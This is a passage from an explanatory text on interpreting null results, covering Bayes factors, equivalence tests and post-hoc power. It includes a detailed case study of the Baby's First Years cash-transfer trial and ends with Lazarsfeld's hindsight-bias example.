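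A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which at least one of the hypotheses covers a range of effect sizes. In the drug trials discussed earlier, the likelihood ratio compared "no effect" with one specific effect. Usually nobody can specify a single effect size, so the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability over many.

For the reading app, let one hypothesis be that the effect is exactly zero. Let the alternative be that the effect is not zero and comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. Under the first hypothesis, a trial's estimate differs from zero only through chance error, so it follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the standard error s. Under the alternative, the true effect varies as well, so the estimates spread more widely, with a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²), where τ is 0.20. The Bayes factor is the height of the first curve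 at the observed estimate x divided by the height of the second:

BF = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp{−½[x²/s² − x²/(s² + τ²)]}.

For trial A the heights are 3.52 and 1.74, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.0 in favour of exactly zero. For trial B they are 4.84 and 1.88, which gives 2.6. Someone who began 50% sure of exactly zero should be 67% sure after trial A and 72% sure after trial B. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is "substantial" evidence and one above 10 is "strong", so neither trial reaches the lower threshold.

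### "Too small to matter" and "exactly zero"

Trial B gives very good evidence that the effect is smaller than 0.20 but very weak evidence that it is zero. Both can be true because a small effect is also likely under the alternative hypothesis, which has about 68% of its probability between −0.20 and 0.20. An estimate of 0.05 therefore fits the alternative nearly as well as it fits zero.

A Bayesian can also test for equivalence, by comparing effects inside the range with effects outside it. With the same bell curve of possible effects, the data from trial B favour effects smaller than 0.20 by about 575 to 1, and the data from trial A by about 11 to 1. The Bayes factors for exactly zero are therefore low because of the claim being tested, not because Bayesian methods are cautious in general.

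In a much larger trial, one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose trial C has 40,000 pupils, a standard error of 0.01 and again an estimate of 0.05.

| Trial | Standard error | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval | p-value of the equivalence test | Bayes factor for exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.62 | −0.11 to 0.21 | 0.067 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.03 to 0.13 | 0.001 | 2.6 |
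| C | 0.01 | less than 0.000001 | 0.03 to 0.07 | less than 0.000001 | 1/13,000 |

Trial C shows almost beyond doubt that the app does something, and also that what it does is too small to be worth buying.

### Why the counts are 11, four and one

Pawel and colleagues set the smallest effect of interest at 0.74, which a standard textbook on equivalence testing classifies as "liberal". They used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for the Bayes factors and required a factor above 3 in both studies.

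Three of the four pairs that passed the equivalence test come from one paper, by Lin and colleagues (2012), and resemble trial C. The samples, 514 in the original and 1,153 in the replication, were large enough to distinguish a small effect from zero. Each of the three pairs includes at least one statistically significant result. In two of them the original result was significant, though Lin and colleagues had interpreted it as null. All three pairs therefore fail the "non-significant both times" criterion, so at most one of the 11 pairs that meet it also passes the equivalence test.

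The Goetz experiment is the pair that passed on its Bayes factors, which were 5 and 4.1 in favour of zero effect. It narrowly fails the equivalence test, with p-values of 0.06 in the original and 0.04 in the replication. A reviewer pointed out that such cut-offs are arbitrary. A pair with p-values of 0.049 and 0.049 would pass, while one with 0.051 and 0.001 would fail despite stronger evidence overall. Pawel and colleagues agree, and recommend reading both measures as matters of degree when looking at a single pair. Read that way, both measures give fairly good evidence that the effect in the Goetz experiment is small or absent.

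The Dawson pair could not have passed either test, whatever the experiments had found, because the sample size was 3 in both. Even if that means three in each group, the standard error is about 0.82, so an estimate of exactly zero would have had a 90% interval of roughly −1.3 to 1.3. The Bayes factor for zero could not have exceeded about 2.6. The actual Bayes factors, 1.1 and 1.8, both very slightly favoured an effect.

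Both tests used lenient settings, so strictness doesn't explain the low counts. For 11 pairs to pass the equivalence test, the smallest effect of interest would have to be above 2, more than twice what researchers usually call a large effect. Cancer trials in patients often use margins equivalent to about 0.14. The bell curve for the Bayes factors had a standard deviation of 2, which gives a 69% probability to effects larger than 0.8 in either direction. An alternative that puts so much weight on large effects predicts small estimates badly, which strengthens the relative support for zero. A narrower curve could only have reduced the number of successes, and reaching 11 would take a standard deviation of almost 20.

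Most of the 15 null results are therefore unresolved, since failing an equivalence test does not show that an effect exists. They are unresolved partly because the project chose sample sizes that gave at least 80% power to detect the original estimate. That makes sense for a positive result, but when an original estimate is large only because a tiny experiment was noisy, another tiny experiment is enough to meet the power target.

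Showing that an effect is absent does not always take a much larger study than detecting one. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size needs only about 9% more participants to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of that size when the true effect is zero. But the smallest effect that would matter is usually much smaller than the one researchers hope to find, and halving the effect to be ruled out quadruples the sample needed.

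Pawel and colleagues also examined four null results from replication projects in psychology and experimental philosophy, where the methods disagreed again. In three pairs, the Bayes factors favoured exactly zero but the equivalence test was inconclusive. In the fourth, the reverse was true. Those Bayes factors probably overstate the case for zero. The prior for the alternative hypothesis again had a standard deviation of 2, but on a scale where 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.76. It therefore gave a 62% probability to correlations stronger than 0.76, which few psychologists expect.

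### Who sets the smallest effect of interest?

An equivalence test requires someone to choose the smallest effect that counts as meaningful, and a researcher who wants a null result can set this threshold too high. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) cites strong evidence that medical researchers have done this. Preregistration does not prevent it, because a researcher can preregister an excessively high threshold. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or stakeholders what threshold they would choose and using the median answer.

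Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, accept that the choice is subjective but write that this "is not a flaw", because a stated and justified number is open to scrutiny. In some cases the number has a good external basis. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" at a change of 9 millimetres. The number can also come from theory. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle, perhaps by making it more acidic. If earlier work shows that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, a study that rules out changes of more than 0.1 also rules out acidity as a sufficient explanation. Michelson and Morley could similarly use the Earth's speed to work out how large a shift to expect.

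A researcher can also report the smallest effect that the data rule out, which avoids committing readers to one margin. This is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero, which is 0.21 for trial A and 0.13 for trial B. A school that cares about gains of 0.10 can see that neither trial's data rule out a gain of that size. Koobs and Koning, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, similarly doubt that researchers should reduce the problem to testing a single margin.

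### Who sets the prior?

Bayes factors depend on how large effects are assumed to be under the alternative hypothesis. In trial B, the same data give a Bayes factor for exactly zero of 1.1 when the standard deviation of expected effects is 0.05, 2.6 when it is 0.20, and 24 when it is 2. Someone who wants strong evidence for zero can therefore get it by choosing an alternative with implausibly large effects.

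Pawel and colleagues recommend that people who know the subject specify the alternative before the data come in, and that they report how the result changes under other choices. This is good advice, but a Bayes factor still compares an effect of zero with a particular alternative, so a reader who would have expected smaller effects needs a different Bayes factor.

Large samples make the problem worse. Patra and Jha compare their district trial, with 100 pupils in each group and a gain of 0.30, with a national trial with 10,000 in each group and a gain of 0.03. Both results have a p-value of 0.034. If the expected effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the district result favours a real effect by 2.2 to 1, while the national result favours an effect of exactly zero by about 3.7 to 1. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It arises because, if effects are typically around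 0.5, a gain as small as 0.03 is very unlikely in a trial precise enough to measure it.

A different objection is that testing for exactly zero is pointless, because no effect is ever exactly zero. The statistician John Tukey wrote that the effects of two treatments "are always different—for some decimal place". Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, reply that some effects probably are zero, such as the difference between a homeopathic remedy and a placebo in a well-run study. They add that for other effects, zero is a convenient approximation when the effect is too small to study with realistic samples. Both replies are reasonable, but the second gives up the claim that the effect is exactly zero. People deciding whether to buy an app or prescribe a drug need to know whether its effect is too small to matter. Whether an effect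 is exactly zero matters more when a theory predicts zero, as relativity does for the ether wind.

Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting both an equivalence test, which limits how often researchers will wrongly declare an effect negligible, and a Bayes factor, which measures how far the data should shift someone's belief. Because these are different purposes, they think it is a mistake to ask which method is better.

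### Power computed after the fact

Many researchers have also tried to interpret null results by computing a study's power after it has finished. They assume that the observed estimate is the true effect and calculate how likely the study was to reach significance. If this "observed power" is high but the result was non-significant, they conclude that there is probably no effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals that recommended some kind of power calculation after the experiment. Two of those journals had a policy of asking for one.

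Calculating observed power adds nothing to the p-value, because both are computed from the estimate divided by its standard error, and the only other input to observed power is the significance threshold. Trial A's observed power is 8% and trial B's is 17%. Another trial with an estimate of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.10 would have the same p-value as trial B, 0.32, and so the same observed power. But its 90% interval would run from −0.06 to 0.26, so unlike trial B it could not rule out an effect of 0.20.

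A result exactly at the threshold of p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and less significant results have lower observed power. In ordinary tests, therefore, a non-significant result never has high observed power, the combination that was supposed to support the null.

A more sensible version computes power for an effect that would matter, such as 0.20, instead of the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey reject this too. In one of their examples, a study has an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255, and narrowly misses significance. The study had a 97% chance of a significant result if the true effect was 4, so the power argument, which treats this near miss like an estimate of zero, implies that 4 is very unlikely. Yet the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, which includes 4.

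They also describe a paradox. If two non-significant studies have the same estimate and sample size, the one with less variable data has a lower p-value, and so seems to be stronger evidence against the null. But it also has higher power, which advocates of the power argument would count as evidence for the null. This is less of a paradox than they suggest. Trials A and B fit the description except that their sample sizes differ, and trial B is better evidence that the effect is below 0.20. The power argument gives the right answer there by luck, but it fails for trial C, where it can never be used to show that the effect is negligible because the result is significant. The more precise a study is, the closer to zero its estimate must be for the power argument to apply, when greater precision should make it easier to show that an effect is small.

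Some power calculations made after a study are useful. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that "post hoc" and "observed" are imprecise labels, and cites a warning against extending the criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection. A reader who knows only that a trial of 36 patients was "non-significant" learns a lot from its power to detect a worthwhile effect. The estimate and its standard error, if available, are more informative than the power.

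### How often researchers misread null results

In *A review of high impact journals*, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) examined 50 randomised trials with non-significant main results, published in four leading medical journals between 2017 and 2020. Of the abstracts, 28 concluded that the treatments did not differ, 19 focused on statistical significance, two still favoured one treatment, and one acknowledged uncertainty.

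One of their examples is ORBITA, which compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina. The real procedure increased exercise time by 16.6 seconds more than the placebo did (95% interval −8.9 to 42.0). The ORBITA researchers concluded in their abstract that the real procedure did not increase exercise time by more than the placebo. But they had designed the trial to detect a difference of 30 seconds, which is well inside the interval. The result is about 1.3 times as likely if the effect is 30 seconds as it is if there is no effect, by the likelihood ratio formula given earlier for a single effect size.

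The error seems to be even more common in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 81% interpreted it as showing no effect, and that only about 5% explicitly discussed the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. The 81% is probably an overestimate, because they counted phrases such as "the groups were similar" as errors and, where an article contained several statements, chose the most revealing one. Two independent coders agreed on whether a statement was an error 79% of the time. Counting only articles that made the claim about people in general, and not just about the sample, gives 58%.

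They had expected the error to become rarer but found no significant change. This null result is itself imprecise. The odds ratio for 2021 compared with 2009 was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.28, so the odds of the error could have roughly halved or risen by roughly a quarter.

Fitzgerald tested economists' null claims more directly. He collected 279 from the abstracts of articles published in five top economics journals between 2020 and 2023. Nearly 73% had no qualification, such as a reference to statistical significance or effect size. He could reproduce the estimates behind 135 of the claims, from 81 articles, and he ran equivalence tests on all 876 of those estimates.

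Fitzgerald used two lenient definitions of a negligible effect. When he counted anything below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, 36 to 39% of the estimates failed, depending on how he averaged across claims and articles. When he used a correlation of 0.1 instead, 61 to 63% failed. The estimates failed mainly because they were imprecise, not because they were large. He also asked 62 researchers what failure rate they would accept. Their median answers were 11 to 13%, although they predicted rates of 35 to 38%. The failure rate would drop to 13% only if a correlation of 0.32 counted as negligible, which is larger than nearly three-quarters of the effects economists publish.

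The failure rates show that a large share of the null claims lack adequate support, but not how many are false. An estimate can fail an equivalence test even when the true effect is exactly zero. In that case, an estimate with a standard error of 0.10 would fail to rule out an effect of 0.2 about 72% of the time. Fitzgerald concludes that economists have probably dismissed many meaningful relationships, but his data do not show this.

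Null results from medicine's most prominent journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, look much better. Hoekstra and colleagues checked all 207 original articles it published in 2015 and found that 45 had a null result for a main outcome. They computed Bayes factors for 43 such results, from 36 of those articles, and all 43 favoured no effect. The factors ranged from 2.4 to 561, and only three were below 3. Sample size predicted the strength of the evidence fairly well, but the p-value hardly predicted it at all.

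Two of the trials had nearly the same p-value but very different Bayes factors. In a heart attack trial, 347 of 5,033 patients who had a clot removed during treatment reached the trial's main outcome, compared with 351 of 5,030 who did not (p = 0.90, Bayes factor 77.7). In a cancer screening study, doctors who added a CT scan missed 5 of 19 cancers, compared with 4 of 14 without it (p = 1, Bayes factor 2.7).

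These Bayes factors deserve some scepticism, because the alternative hypothesis treats every combination of rates in the two groups as equally likely. That assumption gives an 81% probability to a difference of more than 10 percentage points, which no cardiologist would have expected from removing a clot. Hoekstra and colleagues chose it as a standard default and do not regard their figures as definitive. The 90% interval for the heart attack trial, from about 0.9 percentage points in favour of clot removal to 0.7 against, is easier to interpret. Whether 9 fewer patients per 1,000 would be too few to matter is a medical judgement, and a Bayes factor of 77.7 for exactly zero difference does not settle it. The interval for the screening study runs from roughly 28 points one way to 24 the other, so it rules out very little.

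In August 2026, Tomek and colleagues wrote that misreading a null result as "no effect" was still one of the most widespread errors in science, and they offered a free online calculator for equivalence tests. They suspect that decades of warnings have failed partly because researchers often need to show that an effect is absent, and the usual tests can't show this. Drug regulators have long used an equivalence test. To show that a generic drug is equivalent to the original, a manufacturer compares the two drugs' levels in the body, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A study too small to find a difference would fail because its interval would be too wide.

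## Baby's First Years and the missing effect of cash on children's development

Most of the null results in the cancer project were too imprecise to show whether there was an effect. Baby's First Years, a trial of cash payments to poor families in the United States, was much larger, and its researchers had stated in advance how big an effect they expected. In May 2025 they reported that four years of payments had made no significant difference to children's language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity. People have since disagreed about whether the money had no effect, was too little to have one, or will have one later.

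### Why the researchers expected an effect

Children from poorer families score lower on average on tests of language and self-control. Lack of money may not be the cause, because poorer families also differ in other ways, such as education and neighbourhood. To separate the effect of money from these other differences, a team that included the neuroscientist Kimberly Noble and the economist Greg Duncan recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the federal poverty line. The team recruited them between May 2018 and June 2019 in 12 maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and the Twin Cities.

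A computer randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20. The money arrived on a debit card, and the mothers could spend it however they liked. The larger payment was about 18% of the average mother's income. The team planned 40 months of payments but extended them twice and made the last one in September 2025, when the children were about six.

In their registry entry, the Baby's First Years researchers describe two ways money might help. Parents could invest more in their children, for example by buying books or spending more time with them. They might also be less stressed, and therefore warmer and more responsive.

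The team expected an effect of at least 0.20 standard deviations, or 3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. They took this figure from studies of welfare experiments and of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid workers. They recruited enough mothers to have 80% power to detect an effect of that size even if a fifth of the families dropped out.

The earlier evidence had gaps. Parents must work to get the tax credit, so its benefits may not come from the money alone. Most of the studies also looked at older children. Only one randomised trial, in Ecuador, had tested monthly unconditional cash for mothers, and it found no main effect on young children's development.

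### Brain activity at age one

The first results came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Researchers divide this activity into frequency bands, from slow (theta) to fast (alpha, beta and gamma). As children grow, slow activity tends to decrease and fast activity tends to increase. Several small studies had found more slow activity and less fast activity in children from poor families.

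The team preregistered their hypotheses, which means that they recorded them publicly before seeing the data. They predicted that infants in the high-cash group would have more activity in the three fast bands and less in theta. The pandemic ended home visits in March 2020, which left them with usable recordings from 435 infants. Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a poverty reduction intervention on infant brain activity*, reported these differences in the absolute amount of activity:

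| Band | Difference (standard deviations) | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Beta | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Gamma | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Theta | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The correction is needed because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The team used the preregistered Westfall–Young method. This method repeatedly reshuffles the data as if the payments made no difference, and counts how often the lowest p-value is as low as the one observed. After the correction, none of the four differences was significant. The team also tested each band's share of total activity, and none of those four differences was significant even before correction.

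Troller-Renfree and colleagues called for caution and replication but judged the findings "important and unlikely to be spurious", partly because all three fast bands differed in the predicted direction. They also combined the three bands into an index, which gave a difference of 0.25 (p = 0.02), but they chose the index after seeing the data. The bands are also so highly correlated that their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

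The result also depended on adjusting for differences between the families. With an adjustment only for the city, the p-values are about 0.10 for beta and 0.13 for gamma. The fuller adjustment was preregistered and legitimate, but it lowered the p-values by raising the estimates, not by making them more precise. With so few infants, an estimate had to be about 0.2 to reach significance. If the true difference was 0.1, any significant estimate would have been about twice the true size.

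The team then made the combined index their primary brain outcome for age four. This is a good use of preregistration because it turns a pattern noticed in one dataset into a prediction about the next.

### Seven outcomes at age four

Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, reported on 891 children. None of the four primary and three secondary outcomes they had preregistered differed significantly between the groups. The table converts six of their estimates and standard errors to standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning a benefit from the larger payment. The last column shows what someone who had expected an effect of about 0.20 should believe after seeing the results.

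| Outcome | Children | Estimate | 95% interval | Updated expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (primary) | 700 | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Executive function (primary) | 783 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour and emotions (primary) | 882 | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Fast brain activity (primary) | 637 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Non-verbal reasoning (secondary) | 769 | −0.09 | −0.24 to 0.05 | 0.01 |
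| Early literacy (secondary) | 754 | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.05 |

Executive function is the ability to control attention and switch between rules. The seventh outcome was whether a child had been diagnosed with a developmental condition. The diagnosis rate was about 1 percentage point higher in the high-cash group, with an interval from −3 to 5. The team had not predicted a direction, because money might lower the rate by reducing such conditions or raise it by helping families get a diagnosis.

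The six estimates in the table average almost exactly zero. The intervals exclude a benefit of 0.20 for four of the outcomes and narrowly include it for executive function. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.20 uses the narrower 90% interval. It would rule out effects of that size for every outcome except brain activity, where a benefit that large remains possible, and reasoning, where a harm that large remains possible. Only the interval for reasoning excludes a benefit of 0.10.

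To work out the last column, suppose someone's prior for the effect is a bell curve centred on m = 0.20 with a standard deviation of τ = 0.10. If a trial gives an estimate x with standard error s, the posterior is a bell curve centred on

(m/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²).

For vocabulary, x is −0.026 and s is 0.073. The prior gets a weight of 1/0.10² = 100 and the trial a weight of 1/0.073² = 188. The posterior mean is (100 × 0.20 − 188 × 0.026)/288, or about 0.05, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√288, or about 0.06.

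This person began with a 50% probability that the effect on vocabulary was at least 0.20 and should now put that probability below 1%. They should still be 81% sure that the effect is positive, down from 98%. A sceptic whose prior had the same spread but was centred on zero should be 38% sure. Both should now think a large benefit is very unlikely, but they can still disagree about whether there is a small one.

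The estimate for brain activity, however, is 0.097, almost exactly halfway between zero and 0.20, so the likelihood ratio between those two values is about 1. It is also only 1.2 standard errors below the 0.25 from age one. This non-significant result fails to confirm the original finding but is hardly evidence against it.

Because the study was preregistered, readers can see where the researchers changed their plans. They had intended to measure IQ as a primary outcome. After testing 71 children, they found that 21% had the lowest possible score on one of the test's two parts, so they dropped that part and made the other, the reasoning test, a secondary outcome. They also added controls for the child's age and for who did the testing. Without the fuller set of controls, the estimate for vocabulary would have been −0.11, so the controls did not hide a benefit.

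Preregistration also protected the trial from a false alarm about harm. One of 17 supplementary comparisons was significant, with 7.6% of the high-cash children showing worrying levels of anxiety and depression, against 4.3% of the others (p = 0.048). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 17 tests.

### Later brain results

In *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan (2026) found more alpha activity in the high-cash group at age four but no difference in beta or gamma, the two bands with the largest differences at age one. This analysis of separate bands was exploratory, and the researchers ask for replication.

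Baby's First Years' *Statistical Analysis Plans for Phase 1 and Phase 2* (2026) reports that the combined index at age six again differed in the predicted direction, with a p-value below 0.10. For that age, the team had switched to one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value when the observed difference is in that direction. If the reported value is one-tailed, the usual two-tailed p-value could be as high as 0.20.

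The theta result shows the disadvantage of one-tailed tests, which cannot detect an effect opposite to the one predicted. The team had predicted less theta in the high-cash group but found more in absolute terms, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, about as large as the alpha difference. For age eight they will keep their original hypothesis but also report two-tailed tests, and they now think more theta in the high-cash group is plausible. That result would have to count as evidence against the idea that money helps the brain mature if the predicted decrease would have supported it.

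Absolute alpha activity was higher in the high-cash group at all three ages, with p-values below 0.10 or 0.05. This is the most consistent brain result, but the team never made it a primary outcome.

### Epigenetic ageing

In September 2026 the trial produced a positive result. Raffington, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers*, analysed methylation in saliva samples that 735 of the children had given at age four. Methylation consists of chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active and that change with age. DunedinPACE, a measure that uses these marks to estimate how fast a person is ageing, was 0.17 standard deviations lower in the high-cash group (95% interval 0.01 to 0.32, p = 0.037), which suggests slower ageing.

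The team preregistered this outcome, listing it as secondary before the age-four visits began. They published a detailed analysis plan after collecting the saliva but before generating any epigenetic data. They had also predicted the direction, so they did not find this pattern by searching the data.

But it was one of four main predictions. The team had also expected slower ageing in the mothers, and higher scores in both mothers and children on Epigenetic-*g*, a methylation measure related to cognitive ability. The mothers showed no difference on either measure. The children's Epigenetic-*g* was lower in the high-cash group, the opposite of the prediction. The difference was 0.15 (p = 0.077) when the team calculated the children's scores separately and 0.19 (p = 0.016) when it calculated them together with their mothers' scores. The preregistered plan had not specified which method to use.

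Multiplying the p-value for DunedinPACE by four, the simplest correction for four tests, gives 0.15. Raffington and colleagues corrected only for two supplementary ageing measures, on which they had predicted no effect. The likelihood ratio for DunedinPACE is about 9 to 1 in favour of a benefit of 0.20 over none. For Epigenetic-*g*, calculated separately for children, it is over 1,000 to 1 against a benefit of that size. If the first ratio is evidence that cash helps children, the second is evidence that it does not help in all the ways the team expected.

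The meaning of the ageing result is also unclear. DunedinPACE came from a study of adults aged 26 to 45, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it in children. The average four-year-old in the trial scored 1.48, which is nominally one and a half years of ageing per calendar year but not a literal rate. On the same scale, the difference between the groups was 0.011, or about four days a year. The measure was not significantly correlated with the children's brain activity, vocabulary, executive function, body mass index or general health.

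Dolan (2026) reported the finding for the news site PsyPost and stated it as fact in the headline, *Giving low-income mothers a monthly cash stipend slows their children's biological aging*. Duke University's population research institute was more careful, describing a "small difference in an indicator" in *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*.

### How many outcomes has the trial tested?

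The team tested eight brain measures at age one, seven outcomes at age four and four main epigenetic predictions, 19 in all. Before correction, three were significant in the predicted direction: beta, gamma and DunedinPACE. If cash had no effect and the tests were independent, we would expect about 0.5 such results. Three is more than that, but beta and gamma are so closely related that they are nearly the same result.

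These 19 are only part of the trial. Baby's First Years' *Publications, by date of publication* lists 23 published papers and seven working papers. Their subjects include mothers' employment, mental health, substance use and contraception, breastfeeding, house moves, violence between partners, and children's diet and sleep. With so many outcomes, some will differ between the groups by chance, and readers who see only the paper with a positive result can't tell how many others there were. The best check is to repeat the test, and the team has preregistered the same predictions for DunedinPACE and Epigenetic-*g* at ages six and eight.

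### Explanations offered after the null

The expected effect of 0.20, like the expected shift in the ether experiment, depended on several assumptions, and the trial tested some of them directly. Families received the money, and after three years only five had never withdrawn any. Parents in the high-cash group spent more money on books and toys and more time reading and telling stories. But the payments did not reduce hardship or stress, or improve mothers' mental health, so they could not help children by those means. The extra spending and time with children either did not improve their development or improved it too little for the trial to detect.

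An explanation devised after a null result will naturally fit it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone began with a 60% probability that the payments would raise vocabulary by 0.20 by age four, 20% that they would help only later, and 20% that they would never help. The vocabulary result is about 120 times more probable under either of the last two explanations than under the first, so the first falls to about 1% and the others rise to about 49% each. The result is equally probable whether the effect is delayed or absent, so it is important to know what each explanation predicts next and whether anyone proposed it beforehand.

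**The payments were too small.** Inflation cut their purchasing power by about 18% over the four years, and 91% of the families still had incomes below twice the poverty line. But before the results came in, the team had argued that the amount was enough, because earlier studies had linked similar sums to better school achievement. Noble and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. If this explanation is right, larger payments should work, and these payments should have helped the poorest families most. The team had planned to compare families by depth of poverty, but only as an exploratory analysis.

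**The pandemic may have hidden the effect.** Nobody could have proposed this explanation in 2018. In 2021, mothers in both groups were eligible for about $15,000 in tax credits and relief payments, which may have made an extra $313 a month matter less. But in December 2022, after most of this had happened, the team posted an analysis plan that still cited effects of around 0.20 and mentioned the pandemic only as a disruption to data collection. Noble and colleagues also point out that the payments' effects on parents' spending and time with their children were similar before, during and after the pandemic. If the pandemic did hide the effect, a difference might appear as the children get older without such aid, and a trial with children born later should find one.

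**The effect will come later.** Raffington and colleagues note that some other childhood programmes have had delayed benefits. The Baby's First Years team had partly prepared for a delay. In 2022 they wrote that they did not know whether the brain differences would lead to differences in skills, and in August of that year they told families about the second extension. But they had designed the original trial to find effects by age three. This explanation predicts differences at ages six and eight, and a paper on the primary outcomes at ages four and six is under review. If the later results are also null, supporters could say the effect will appear in adolescence, but each postponement would make the explanation less credible unless they had said in advance when to expect the effect. Because of the Epigenetic-*g* result, Raffington and colleagues also mention that the payments could lead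 to worse cognitive outcomes later.

**The tests were too noisy.** Research staff said it was hard to keep the children's attention. Random error makes an effect look smaller in standard deviations. The observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is not error. For a true effect of 0.20 to look like 0.12, the top of the interval for vocabulary, the reliability would have to be only about a third. That seems unlikely, because vocabulary scores correlated 0.52 with literacy scores and 0.41 with reasoning scores. The team had also described the tests in advance as validated and reliable. If noise is the problem, measures that do not depend on a child's attention on one day should show a benefit. The team plans to look at two such measures, special education and repeating a school year.

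**Extra income alone does not affect early development.** This is the only one of the five explanations that the team clearly named beforehand, since the trial was designed to test it. If it is right, the results at ages six and eight should also be null. Noble and colleagues limit it to "the contemporary policy context", so cash might still matter more where families get less help from the state.

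The later waves will be better at detecting a large delayed effect than at distinguishing a small effect from none. The team's plan for ages six and eight, dated two months after they published the null result, again cites effects of around 0.20. The updated expectation for vocabulary is 0.05. If that is the true effect, a wave of 800 children would have only about a 17% chance of detecting it, even with a one-tailed test.

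### Does the null weaken the case for cash payments?

In *Does Giving Families Money Improve Child Outcomes?*, the economist Emily Oster wrote that the result surprised researchers. She expected some people to seize on it and others to reject it, and both happened. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published *Free Cash to Poor Families Isn't Helping the Kids*, which cites the trial to argue against pilot programmes that give cash to mothers involved with the child welfare system. Those programmes aim to prevent abuse and neglect, so the finding that cash did not reduce mothers' stress is more relevant to them than the children's test scores.

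In *The New York Times Missed the Real Story on UBI and Kids*, the basic-income advocate Scott Santens objected to a report that the trial had "weakened" the case for guaranteed incomes. He argues that readers should interpret the trial in light of its design and decades of long-run results from other cash programmes. The anti-poverty organisation CLASP (2025) emphasises that the study took place during the pandemic. Stewart's review for the Scottish Parliament, *The impact of cash transfers in the first 1000 days*, concludes that cash for mothers during pregnancy and the early years can improve health. That evidence is compatible with the trial's null results, which mostly concern cognition and behaviour and came from payments that began after birth.

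Santens is right that one trial should not replace all earlier evidence. But the prior centred on 0.20 already represents that evidence, and the trial lowers the expected effect on vocabulary to 0.05. Using the earlier evidence to raise that figure again would count that evidence twice. To still expect an effect of about 0.17 after the trial, someone would have needed a prior with a standard deviation of 0.03, which means being 95% sure beforehand that the effect was between 0.14 and 0.26. Studies of mostly older children, whose parents often had to work to get the money, could hardly justify that much confidence about unconditional payments from birth.

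The results therefore weaken the argument that about $300 a month will noticeably raise test scores by age four, but they hardly affect the case for giving poor families more to live on, which the payments did. The results also don't rule out a benefit of 0.10 on most of the outcomes. By age four, one group had received roughly $15,000 more per family than the other. Whether a benefit of that size would justify the expense is a policy question, and the team did not specify in advance the smallest effect that would.

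## Fischhoff's experiments on how a known outcome comes to look predictable

After the Baby's First Years team reported its null results, people soon had several explanations for them. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had shown how easily people can explain almost any finding after the fact. He was reviewing *The American Soldier*, which drew on surveys of about half a million American soldiers in the Second World War. He expected some readers to dismiss such research as a laborious proof of the obvious, so he listed six of its findings and explained why each was only natural. Four of them were roughly as follows.

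| Finding on Lazarsfeld's list | Why it seems obvious | What the surveys found |
|---|---|---|
| Better-educated men had more psychological symptoms | Intellectuals are less stable than ordinary people | Less-educated men had more |
| Men from the country were in better spirits than men from cities | They were used to hardship | Men from cities were in better spirits |
| Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Pacific | They were used to hot weather | Southerners coped no better |
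| Men were keener to go home during the fighting than after Germany surrendered | Nobody wants to be killed | Men were keener afterwards |

Lazarsfeld then told readers that every statement was the "direct opposite" of what the researchers had found. He said that if he had given the real findings first, readers would have called those obvious too. "Direct opposite" is not quite right for the statement about Southerners, because the surveys found no difference there. That null result would have been just as easy to explain, since anyone might get used to the heat after a few weeks.

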